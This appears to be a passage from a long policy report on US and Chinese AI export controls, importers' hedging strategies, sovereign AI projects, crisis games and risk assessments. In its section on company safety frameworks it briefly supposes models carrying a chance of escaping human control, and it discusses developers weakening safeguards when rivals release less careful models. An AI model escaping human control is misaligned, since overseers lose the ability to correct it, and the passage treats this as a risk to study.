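The draft leaves much of the open-model trade alone, exempting technology that is already public and promising simplified licences for open-source exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through an API. Deploying a restricted model overseas would count as an export, but a Chinese company using its own foreign data centres could qualify for automatic approval. The draft would therefore favour Chinese firms that host models abroad over those that give the weights to a foreign host, which would give Beijing more control over the service.

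Companies must register exports of the 40 technologies while the draft rules are pending, a requirement ChinaTalk calls unprecedented. The rules would exempt weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final version takes effect. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so registration has not stopped leading open releases.

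If the draft becomes law, Beijing will have a specific legal power to withhold the next version of a Chinese model from a particular country.

### Promoting and restricting at different layers

Both governments now promote some layers of the AI stack while they restrict others, and sometimes do both at the same layer.

| Layer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Promotes sales to partners. Limits sales to China and requires licences for five more countries | Proposes controls on some AI chip designs |
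| Data centres | Approves large American-run sites in Qatar. Limits the computing power that sites abroad can sell to Chinese companies | Favours Chinese-owned sites abroad. Proposes controls on computing-cluster technology |
| Models | Promotes American models in export packages. Blocked foreign access to two models for 18 days in June 2026 | Promotes open weights. Proposes licences for the largest and best models |

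On Monday, 16 November, the United States selected 33 export groups and filed the remote-access rule. These actions can be consistent, since a government can welcome Qatar as a customer and turn away a Chinese laboratory. But that day a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil saw both an offer of American technology and a new licence requirement for the chips to run it.

### Did one side's exports provoke the other's measures?

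A measure's date can rule out some explanations for it, because it can't be a response to something that happened after officials had prepared it. The reasons governments give also help, though they may hide their real motives.

| Date | Measure | Official reason | Did the rival's exports prompt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | US issues the Diffusion Rule | National security and foreign policy | DeepSeek R1 can't have, because it came out a week later |
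| 23 July 2025 | US orders support for AI exports | Partly to reduce reliance on adversaries' systems | Very likely in part |
| 26 July 2025 | China publishes its action plan | Cooperation and help for developing countries | The US order was only three days old |
| July 2026 | China launches the Shanghai organisation | Shared rules and standards | Unclear, but Li had proposed it a year earlier |
| 16 October 2026 | China proposes export controls | Preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control | No clear sign |
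| 19 November 2026 | US limits remote use of chips | Stopping evasion of chip controls | No, it responds to Chinese firms renting chips |

The evidence that competition from rival exporters shapes policy is strongest for American export promotion. The White House named rival suppliers as a reason for its 2025 order. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also describes the programme as a way to win foreign buyers from Chinese competitors. American companies would have wanted help with sales anyway, so Chinese exports probably increased Washington's effort without being its only cause. Kimi K3 likewise revived year-old proposals to limit Chinese models.

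Evidence that American exports provoked China's draft controls is much weaker. Beijing has openly retaliated on other occasions. In August 2026 it announced five countermeasures after American agencies restricted Chinese drones and other goods, and its Commerce Ministry said it had no choice but to retaliate, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that studies trade controls. Officials gave no such explanation for the draft in October. The draft also covers 12 solar and five biomedical technologies, which a dispute over AI models would not explain. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, presents the draft as a routine update.

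That account is probably too charitable. China added algorithms to the same list in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's owner sold its American business to an American company. The new draft may also be a response to Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing had the deal reversed, and the registration rules now cover such transfers of control to foreign owners. Officials in Beijing may therefore have worried more about American companies buying Chinese technology than about American models winning customers abroad.

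China also seems to have copied American methods. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice. China may be responding to the same fear of misuse or theft, without intending to punish anyone.

The effects of American restrictions are easier to trace than those of exports. When Washington limited chip sales to China, Chinese companies responded by renting the chips in other countries, and Washington limited the rentals in response. The dispute also affected third countries such as Malaysia.

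Trade diplomacy has sometimes slowed these reactions. Hindustan Times reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had been reluctant to anger Beijing during trade negotiations, and officials considered a disclosure rule partly for the same reason. If the negotiations broke down, Washington could list more Chinese laboratories, and Beijing could start refusing licences once its draft became law.

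## Policy records and interviews from importing countries

A state without a frontier developer can prepare for losing access to foreign models in five main ways. It can negotiate guarantees of access, run open weights on its own computers, buy from several suppliers, share computing power with neighbours or train a national model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining the first four and would limit national training to adapting someone else's open weights to local needs. The dollar figures below are their rough estimates.

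| Choice | Likely cost | Protects against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access guarantees | Political concessions | A sudden cut-off | Worthless if the exporter breaks its word |
| Open weights run at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a hosted model, foreign access to sensitive data | Imported chips, weaker results on the hardest tasks |
| Several suppliers | Extra contracts and regular testing | One firm's prices, failure or withdrawal | One government order can stop several firms from the same country |
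| Pooled regional capacity | Billions for the largest sites, split between members | National budgets that are too small | Disputes between members, imported chips |
| National model adapted from open weights | Under $10 million per model | Poor service in local languages | Quality depends on the foreign original |
| National model at the frontier | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027, plus $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster | Reliance on foreign models | Imported chips, costs that rise every year |

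Woodward and Rogoyski think the last choice is out of reach for a state that starts with little, because it would lack the power supply, researchers and money. But better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years the same result takes an eighth as much. A determined state can therefore build last year's model. That model is good enough to sort security alerts or rank flaws for patching, but attackers may be using a newer one.

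As a fallback, they advise having at least two suppliers, preferably from different exporting countries, keeping an open-weight model at home, and regularly practising the switch to it. They want governments to store the weights themselves and own enough machines to run them. An importer that ran its fallback on rented machines could lose it if Washington, having cut off the main model, also restricted which Chinese models American and allied companies could host.

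Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, matches the remedy to the risk:

- **Price rises.** The importer needs software that lets it swap one model for another.
- **Throttling.** A supplier short of computing power may serve its own training runs or domestic customers first. Nobody can stockpile a running model the way countries stockpile oil, so Leicht suggests buying from hosts in several places.
- **A complete cut-off.** The importer needs secure computers at home for national security work, and perhaps a weaker developer in an allied country, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback.

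Leicht warns that a country preparing for a complete cut-off by running its whole economy on home-built models would go broke before the cut-off came.

### What importers have built

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government projects meant to strengthen domestic AI. To be included, a project needs a documented government commitment, real resources and a stated national interest. Where budgets are public, the minimum is $2 million for computing and $250,000 for models or data. The index excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made access to a commercial model, so it covers efforts to build AI but misses the most common way of importing it.

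CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that its index of sovereign AI projects grew from one in January 2023 to 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. Forty per cent of those countries had only one project. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes nearly two thirds of disclosed investment to the United Arab Emirates and Japan. These totals include announced plans as well as money already spent, so they overstate what exists.

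| Importer | Main effort | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Up to seven large computing centres, called gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private hoped for | Tender opened July 2026, first sites due about mid-2028 |
| Japan | Noetra, which develops models for robots and industry | Investment from 44 companies and organisations | First major model due around fiscal year 2028 |
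| South Korea | Public support for competing national models | Undisclosed for the leading model | Eight notable models in 2025, by its ministry's count |
| India | 11 projects, the most of any country | UAE finance for one supercomputer | Sarvam and Param2 models launched in February 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon models, data centres | Reportedly $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 | Falcon weights published, Abu Dhabi government cloud running |
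| Saudi Arabia | The state company HUMAIN | Over $100 billion planned | Target of 2,200 megawatts of data centres |
| South Africa | Shared computing at the University of Cape Town | $4.2 million | In development, with about 100 users planned in the first year |

Europe's €30 billion plan is large by European standards but small next to American spending. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. The European money, spread over several years, equals about 5% of that. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices it would buy roughly seven to twelve clusters of 100,000 chips, while a single American site, Colossus 2, already has some 550,000 chips. Brookings blames competition among member states over where to put the computers and whose national champion will lead. Gaia-X, an earlier European cloud project, had little capital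 and no single party responsible for a product. Its years of work on standards produced no rival to the American cloud companies.

South Korea has gotten more from its spending. A group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, from scratch and published the weights. Training used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the computing cost was $4.5 million to $6.7 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. This supports the view that a mid-sized economy can afford a respectable model. It doesn't show that the model is competitive, and Brookings says Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones.

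Smaller models can still be useful. CNAS reports that countries train about 40% of national models from scratch, and that about two thirds of these have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one of them, Switzerland's Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout. This is one comparison on one task, but a model that does that task well is enough for a canton that can't send such documents abroad.

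Budgets in the index are hard to compare because they cover different things. CNAS lists $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. That is up to $885,000 per chip, many times the price of a chip, so the budget must cover much more than hardware. The Cape Town grant pays only for infrastructure. It is part of a wider African effort that CNAS began to record only in 2026, when Ghana and South Africa launched the first computing projects in sub-Saharan Africa that met its criteria. Kenya is seeking foreign partners for a geothermal-powered data-centre campus, which would bring hosting to the country but leave it reliant on foreign hardware and platforms.

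Britain has funded almost everything on Woodward and Rogoyski's list of attainable goals. It has committed £2 billion to public computing, funds a respected testing institute and expects a national open-weight model in late 2026. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users still lost access to Fable 5 in June. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country this well equipped remains exposed mainly through diplomacy.

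### What buyers say they want

Governments design these programmes, but developers and companies choose most of the models in daily use. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that African developers choose models based on affordability, access and control, and that their use of Chinese models "should not be read as choosing China". For example, the developer of Sunflower, a language model for Uganda, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train, needed less computing power to run and could fit on a phone. Developers could also train them for speech, which matters where fewer people can read.

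Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), from China's state news agency, presents the Sunflower project as a success for Qwen. Ernest Mwebaze, who leads the project, tested Chinese and American models and found Qwen better at Ugandan languages, cheaper and easier to adapt. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that an importer using open-weight models can switch suppliers between projects.

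Xinhua also interviewed Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur who spent about $25,000 on a searchable database of a million legal files. Simons estimated that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost over $1 million. At Fable 5.2's list price, $1 million would pay for reading about 125,000 tokens per file, roughly the length of a 200-page book. The estimate therefore seems to assume very long files, repeated processing or years of use. A cheaper American model would also reduce the difference in cost. Even so, open weights probably made the project affordable for a business this small.

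Companies in Southeast Asia gave similar reasons to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business. A researcher at a Jakarta think tank said Indonesian developers consider Claude better but "will always pick the cheapest one". A Malaysian consultant wanted the largest open model available, and no Western developer offered one of that size. The head of another Malaysian company's AI laboratory preferred open models because the creators of closed models will always control them.

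Many of these buyers already use both American and Chinese models. Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up, writes software with Claude Code and uses Qwen to create characters for virtual worlds. Its chief executive guessed that half of Singapore's AI developers were testing both Chinese and Western models and the other half used only Western ones. According to Xinhua, Curacel, a Nigerian insurance technology company, uses Zhipu's models for high-volume work such as data extraction and continues to use Western models too.

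The interviewees number a few dozen at most, and reporters chose them because they had a story to tell about Chinese AI. Xinhua also has a political reason to present that story favourably. The interviews are good evidence of some developers' reasons, but not of how common those reasons are.

A larger survey of executives suggests that established companies find switching much harder than start-ups do. IBM's *The Calculus of AI Sovereignty* reports that 71% would find it difficult to switch their main AI supplier or model, and only 9% have an excellent understanding of their AI dependencies. The survey covered 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries and 17 industries between February and April 2026, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. IBM has a commercial interest in the topic because it sells services to companies with this problem, but the answers fit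 the finding from Microsoft's cloud that more than half of companies use a single model in a given month. To switch, a bank may have to retest hundreds of systems, while a start-up with one product can rewrite it in days.

### Trust in American and Chinese AI

The best recent evidence on public trust is a poll by the London consultancy Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, clear majorities in 11 of them, including Britain, Canada and France, believed China was ahead of the United States in AI. People trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese models and, just behind them, American ones. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Outside the United States, 19% of people said they did not trust an American model, but most people who distrusted American models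 still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Stated distrust is therefore a poor predictor of what people will do. It may matter more when a government chooses for them, since more than three quarters of those polled thought it important to keep their data in their own country. The countries polled also include Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026). The GZERO article appeared ten days after the June order, so most of the interviews probably took place before people had heard of the order.

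Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), which draws on daily tracking in more than 40 countries, found trust in AI brands stable or rising in most places outside the English-speaking world. Cyprus Insider's *Sovereign AI Emerges as Priority for Firms Evaluating Vendor Origins* reports a study in which 77% of companies considered a supplier's country of origin. That figure doesn't show how many companies would pay more or accept a weaker model because of the supplier's origin.

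### Import, hedge or build?

Advisers disagree most about how much a country should give up for the best model. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers, meaning sizeable economies without a frontier developer, can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They conclude that these countries should import it on good terms and leave the race to build it to others.

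In an essay, Leicht argues that companies with weaker AI could lose to rivals with better AI, as slower traders do in financial markets, and that a country with weaker AI than its attackers accepts a gap in its defences. In Leicht's view, national champions make matters worse if governments protect them by favouring them in public purchasing or burdening foreign competitors. They also fail slowly, so ministers can keep believing that the problem is under control. Leicht wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with several developers and cloud companies, and to set the terms on which their own firms buy.

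The claim that small differences in quality will decide who wins is a forecast. Traffic on OpenRouter is evidence against it for now, because many companies there accept weaker models to save money. The claim is much stronger for cyber defence, because Kimi K3 trailed far behind the best closed models on the hardest attacks.

Brookings gives more weight to choice. It accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole AI stack, and it recommends that middle powers keep buying from both. It wants them to have enough capacity, and enough freedom to move work between suppliers, that losing one wouldn't force a government to give in to foreign pressure. It would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and factories, where buyers may care more about who legally controls a system than about its price. Governments could create the market themselves,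 since public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year.

The plan would need several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings admits that the most likely European and national funds amount to tens of billions. Japan, South Korea and Europe would also have to agree on who pays and who benefits, which Europe has struggled to do on its own. Using existing procurement budgets looks more realistic than raising new funds, though procurement law limits how far governments can favour one another's suppliers.

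European doubts about American packages concern the terms of sale. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, examines the conditions for companies that join the American export programme. In principle, at least 51% of the hardware's value must be American-made, and a package may not include Chinese open-weight models. A foreign "national champion" can be the main model supplier only by special exemption and only in its home country, so Mistral could fill that role in France but not in Germany.

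GPPi fears that Washington could make access to restricted technology depend on buying the whole American stack. An importer that accepted would get excellent technology but lose the protection of having a mix of suppliers. Such a package might still suit a country with little infrastructure, and European companies such as Siemens, Nokia and SAP could gain sales by joining one. GPPi also says the programme may be an unfinished idea that departments understand differently, rather than a grand design.

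CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) suggested that the programme's success could depend on meeting buyers' demands for control. In August CNAS advised Washington to stop seeking full adoption of the American stack abroad, because not even its closest allies would accept that much dependence. It wants the United States to help partners build their own capacity with American technology and to make access more predictable.

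The import camp and the choice camp disagree less than their slogans imply. Leicht, in the import camp, also wants several suppliers and an allied fallback, and Brookings, in the choice camp, also wants to buy American models. The sensible mix depends on the task. A cyber agency should pay for frontier models and negotiate hard for continued access, but most offices don't need to.

Hedging also requires exporters to tolerate it. Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a country can balance between the United States and China while they compete for sales, but must choose a patron if they restrict access to their best models. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that would tell 35 governments that membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, rules out "duplicative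 initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's AI organisation, and built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI. Washington's treatment of Kazakhstan will be better evidence of its tolerance for hedging than the draft letter is.

### Where the dependence goes

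CNAS concludes that a national data centre built to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". More than three fifths of the projects in its index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Japan's Noetra has domestic investors but plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

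The move from models to chips still reduces the damage that a sudden order can do. If Washington stops hosted access, the service ends that day, whereas chips already in the country keep running after sales stop. A country that normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year would still have about 80% of its capacity after one year and 60% after two, ignoring breakdowns and software updates. That gives both governments time to negotiate. But chips are harder to replace than models. An importer that loses Claude can try Kimi K3 the same week, but nobody outside China has an equally good substitute for the American chip industry.

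A buyer that owns the building may still lack this protection if someone else runs the machines. Oracle operates Abu Dhabi's government cloud, so an American order to Oracle could interrupt it even though the data never leaves the emirate. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how technology companies sell "sovereignty-as-a-service" and relays a warning that such products can disguise continued reliance on the United States. A buyer can test a claim of sovereignty by asking whether its own staff could keep the system running if the vendor's staff left.

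Using open weights can shift a country's dependence from one exporter to the other, but so far this has happened less in national projects than in commercial use. Of the 25 model projects in the index that disclose which weights they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025 but are now the basis for projects in six countries. As with Rakuten and AI Singapore, dependence on Beijing stays slight as long as more than one country publishes good open models, because adapting a different one costs only a few million dollars.

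Switching between American and Chinese AI could also become more expensive. *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group article, argues that the two countries' AI stacks are growing incompatible and that companies and governments may soon have to choose one. At present an importer can run a Chinese model on American chips, and many hedges rely on this combination. If new Chinese models ran well only on Chinese hardware, an importer with a data centre full of Nvidia chips could no longer use them as a fallback.

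Hedging reduces dependence for routine work, because the importer can keep a good substitute and practise using it, but it changes little for the hardest cyber tasks until open models catch up. Until then, a ministry that needs those abilities still relies on an exporter's permission. Importers that supply something the exporter needs, such as Dutch lithography machines or South Korean memory chips, have the best chance of turning that permission into an enforceable agreement.

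## Scenario exercises, expert judgement and risk assessments

No exporter has cut off a country that had relied on its models for years, and no known crisis has begun with an AI sale. Governments still have to decide on licences and access guarantees, so analysts estimate the effects of AI exports by simulating crises, asking experts, drawing causal diagrams and writing risk assessments. These estimates are judgements, and readers can check them only by identifying the assumptions behind them.

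### Games about AI crises

The RAND Corporation runs a programme of crisis games called Day After, in which players act as senior officials who must agree on advice for the president. Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 two-hour games by October 2025, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of games.

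RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario six times. American players learned that China would spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company told them it had already reached AGI and wanted government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Those who did favoured aggressive action, while players more worried about unsafe AI were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players' beliefs about that advantage would presumably also shape their views on selling advanced models to a country that might pass them to China.

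*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that dealt with access more directly, played in Germany, the Netherlands and France by groups of 15 to 20 senior officials acting as ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model funded by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first round, the government could put pressure on the developer. It lost that leverage in the second, when an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appeared.

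Because the designers wrote the loss of leverage into the scenario, the game can't show how often a rival release would cause it. It is better evidence of what the officials lacked, which included an agreed threshold for declaring a crisis. They also had no independent way to test the model, so they relied on the developer's account of the model's risks. They debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or with potential adversaries as well.

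In Intelligence Rising, another tabletop game, teams usually play four governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that teams playing governments sometimes use military force to stop the leader when they believe they are falling behind. This resembles the reckless behaviour of laggards in formal race models, but players are likely to race partly because the game is about a race.

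AI agents can also act as the players. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), agents represented states, chipmakers and laboratories in a dispute over American chip controls. Most supported adjusting the controls. The agents for China's government and Taiwan supported keeping them, the first because Beijing could use them to justify self-reliance and the second because Taiwan's factories would remain indispensable.

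The agents then formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. The undecided states joined the Western side. When the researchers told each agent to include a rival partner, 37 of 72 coalitions included members from both sides. These coalitions agreed on limited bargains, such as a verified category of weaker chips that both sides could trade, and excluded the most advanced chips. The change suggests that the first result depended heavily on the instructions. It also shows that the agents hadn't looked for some possible bargains.

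A game can also leave out a policy that its designers don't consider. In 2022, Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, organised a classified White House simulation of an AI arms race with China. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, a digest of press coverage, Sullivan acknowledged that the exercise didn't include the possibility that Washington would loosen its own export controls.

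### Written scenarios and the June 2026 shutdown

In *Plausible Tomorrow 3*, a scenario from the Dutch foreign-policy institute Clingendael, Donald Trump gives the European Union an ultimatum in late 2025. The EU must give up Chinese technology, cut Chinese imports and drop most of its ethical rules on AI, or lose American AI products. It complies. Russia, which depends on Chinese systems, fares worse. Chinese companies use software updates to take control of its automated industries, and power grids stop working in regions that resist.

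In *Europe 2031*, a scenario from June 2026, the United States rations frontier AI by country from 2029 because computing power is scarce. Most of Europe is placed in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its supply. In 2031 Washington demands control of the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) describes the threat behind the demand as losing access to American computing power overnight.

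The US order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 tested part of these scenarios. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reported panic among foreign politicians and renewed calls for sovereign AI in Europe, which gets more than 80% of its technology from outside the EU. But the US government made no demands of importers. Clingendael had foreseen that the United States could cut Europe off, but had not foreseen the reason for the shutdown.

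In *Europe 2031*, an open model as capable as Claude Mythos appears in 2027. This may have happened early, since Zhipu reportedly had an open model about as good as Mythos at building exploits by September 2026. In the scenario, the model sets off a wave of ransomware, and the United States and China both ban open frontier models, which neither government has done.

Frederike's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* lists that ban among the premises the scenario depends on, because open models would otherwise give Europe a partial alternative. Clingendael similarly assumes that open models will be far worse than closed ones. Both scenarios make Europe helpless by removing its best substitute, and in Hirschman's theory the availability of substitutes determines an importer's loss. They are useful warnings about what would happen if open models fell far behind, but give little reason to expect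 this.

### Expert judgement

Experts disagree about what makes the AI race dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection of papers commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long period before AGI, when states can't tell how close their rivals are, so faster progress could improve stability. Another paper in the collection is titled "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster". If Kreps is right, selling a strong model abroad might calm rivals by letting them test it, but if competition itself is the danger, the sale could speed up a rival's programme.

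A panel described in Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) considered benchmarks a poor guide to strategic risk. Participants preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. A three-month gap on a benchmark may therefore matter either very little or a great deal to a defence ministry.

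Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a "third stack", in which middle powers would pool their purchasing around open models and varied hardware. It expects them to struggle to act together. Washington might also see the effort as a security threat and try to break it up by offering individual members separate deals. An importer's attempt to reduce its dependence could therefore lead to more American pressure.

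Apparently nobody has surveyed a broad group of specialists on whether exports of frontier models would make war more or less likely. Organisers choose who sits on panels and who writes commissioned papers, so counting these people's votes would reveal little about what experts in general think. Their reasons are more useful. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight possible futures rather than choosing one, including a new cold war in which decentralised development strengthens America's rivals. The Canadian government took part in a full-day scenario exercise in spring 2025, and CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the findings as preliminary.

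Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives a good reason to plan for several futures. Export controls affect how hard it is for China to catch up, which will partly determine whether Beijing decides to race. A forecast that treats China's plans as fixed would therefore misjudge the effect of the controls.

### A map of feedback loops

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, mapped such reactions in a causal loop diagram, which uses arrows to show how each quantity affects the others. Four parts of the diagram matter most for exports:

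- Growth in AI use creates shortages of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Investment relieves the shortages and allows more growth, but each input takes a different time to arrive. If investment comes too late, growth stalls.
- A country that reaches its own limits can use foreign models, data centres and workers. This lets growth continue for longer, but the country becomes reliant on its suppliers.
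- When a rival's AI power grows, a government invests more, which leads the rival to do the same.
- Either side can also try to damage the other's inputs through cyberattacks, economic coercion, propaganda against data centres or physical strikes.

Exports act through the second loop and can trigger the third if a rival sees the importer as aligned with the exporter. Withholding chips returns the importer to the first loop, where it must either invest at home or grow more slowly.

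Clancy and Naugle illustrate the fourth loop with events in the Gulf. On 1 March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate site in the Emirates. A data centre built with an American partner can therefore make its host a target. However, Iran was already at war with the United States, so the strikes aren't evidence that competition over AI would start a war.

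Clancy and Naugle propose separate measures of a country's AI power and its sovereignty. For computing, power is the total available to the country and sovereignty is the share it controls. Suppose an importer has 2 units at home and rents 8 abroad. Its power is 10 and its sovereignty is 20%. If the foreign supplier withdraws, the importer's power falls to 2 and its sovereignty rises to 100%. A government that aimed only to raise its sovereignty score could therefore make itself weaker.

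The diagram contains no numbers, so it can't show which loop is strongest. Clancy and Naugle assume that AI becomes an instrument of national power and that growth levels off as resources run short. They leave out improvements in training efficiency, which could keep a resource-poor importer growing long after the diagram suggests it would stall. They plan to build a numerical simulation.

### Official reviews and risk pathways

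In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reviewed whether to restrict open weights. It looked at marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing weights adds beyond that already posed by closed models and other technology. It recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them yet.

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, the foreign policy part of its review, warned that rivals could adapt the published weights of American models for military use and avoid some of the cost that chip controls were meant to impose. But publishing American models could also keep foreign developers from building on a competitor's models. NTIA called the marginal risk to military research "unknown". It noted that hostile groups had used OpenAI's closed models in cyber operations, which suggests that keeping weights private doesn't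 stop such groups from using a model.

In 2024 many American open models were better than most closed models made elsewhere. The best open models are now Chinese, so publishing an American one would help Chinese laboratories much less than it would have then. It would also give importers an alternative to Chinese weights. NTIA's analysis mostly concerned American security and influence, and it did not estimate whether publication would make a crisis more likely.

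Risk-pathway methods start with a hazard and trace the steps by which it could cause harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies this approach to six risks. Biological, chemical and cyber misuse are first-order effects, because someone uses the model to do harm. Geopolitical risk is the only second-order effect of the six, because the race to build AI raises tension and almost any event could then trigger a war. Chin concludes that managing this risk depends mostly on relations between countries and less on how developers build or release models.

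That conclusion is too narrow for exports, since a government can choose whom to supply and on what terms. Chin also classes geopolitical harm as unintentional, which doesn't fit a supplier that deliberately threatens to cut off supply. Chin assigns no probabilities and says each pathway shows only one possible scenario.

### How AI companies compare themselves with competitors

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will add. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied these frameworks for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025, at least six referred to comparisons with competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

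A risk assessment can measure all the harm a model could do, or only the harm it adds to what competing models already make possible. Under the second, relative approach, a developer might reduce its safeguards after a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. If two models each carry a 1% chance of escaping human control, the second looks no worse than the first in a relative assessment, even though the two together carry roughly twice the risk of one.

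OpenAI said in its framework that it would make such a change only after rigorously confirming the rival's release and concluding that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. It also said it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic said the risk it added would be small and promised to press the US government for regulation.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably. A developer would have to know what the rival's model can do, how well its safeguards work and what would happen if the developer weakened its own. Weakening them leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. If developers weaken their safeguards when these conditions don't hold, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for everyone. A Chinese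 open-weight release could lead an American developer to weaken the safeguards on a model it sells in Brazil, even if nobody there used the Chinese one.

Assessing a model alone can overstate the benefit of refusing a sale, because the refused customer may get the same help from Kimi K3. An exporter needs a relative assessment to estimate what a sale changes, as well as an absolute one to judge whether the total danger has become unacceptable.

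None of the passages that Williams and colleagues quote from the six frameworks considers how a foreign government would react to a release, or whether customers refused access would strengthen a competitor. Anthropic does discuss rival states in a policy paper, *2028 AI leadership*, which argues that acting against chip smuggling and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and that this lead would also make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that policy. Formal race models do not yield a simple answer on whether such a lead would make the world safer.

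### Multiplying the links

An analyst might fear that a crisis will follow if Washington refuses to let a mid-sized country use a leading American model. The analyst estimates how likely each step toward the crisis is, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Link | Probability, given the links before it | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The country adopts a Chinese model | 80% | 80% |
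| Its government comes to depend on that model | 60% | 48% |
| Beijing uses the dependence to win a military concession | 50% | 24% |
| The concession causes a crisis with the United States | 40% | 9.6% |

Three of the four links each have at least a 50% chance of happening, but the chance that all four happen is only about 10%. This figure overstates the effect of the refusal, because the country might have chosen the Chinese model anyway. If there was a 50% chance of that and the later links were unchanged, the risk without the refusal would be 6%, so the refusal would add 3.6 percentage points.

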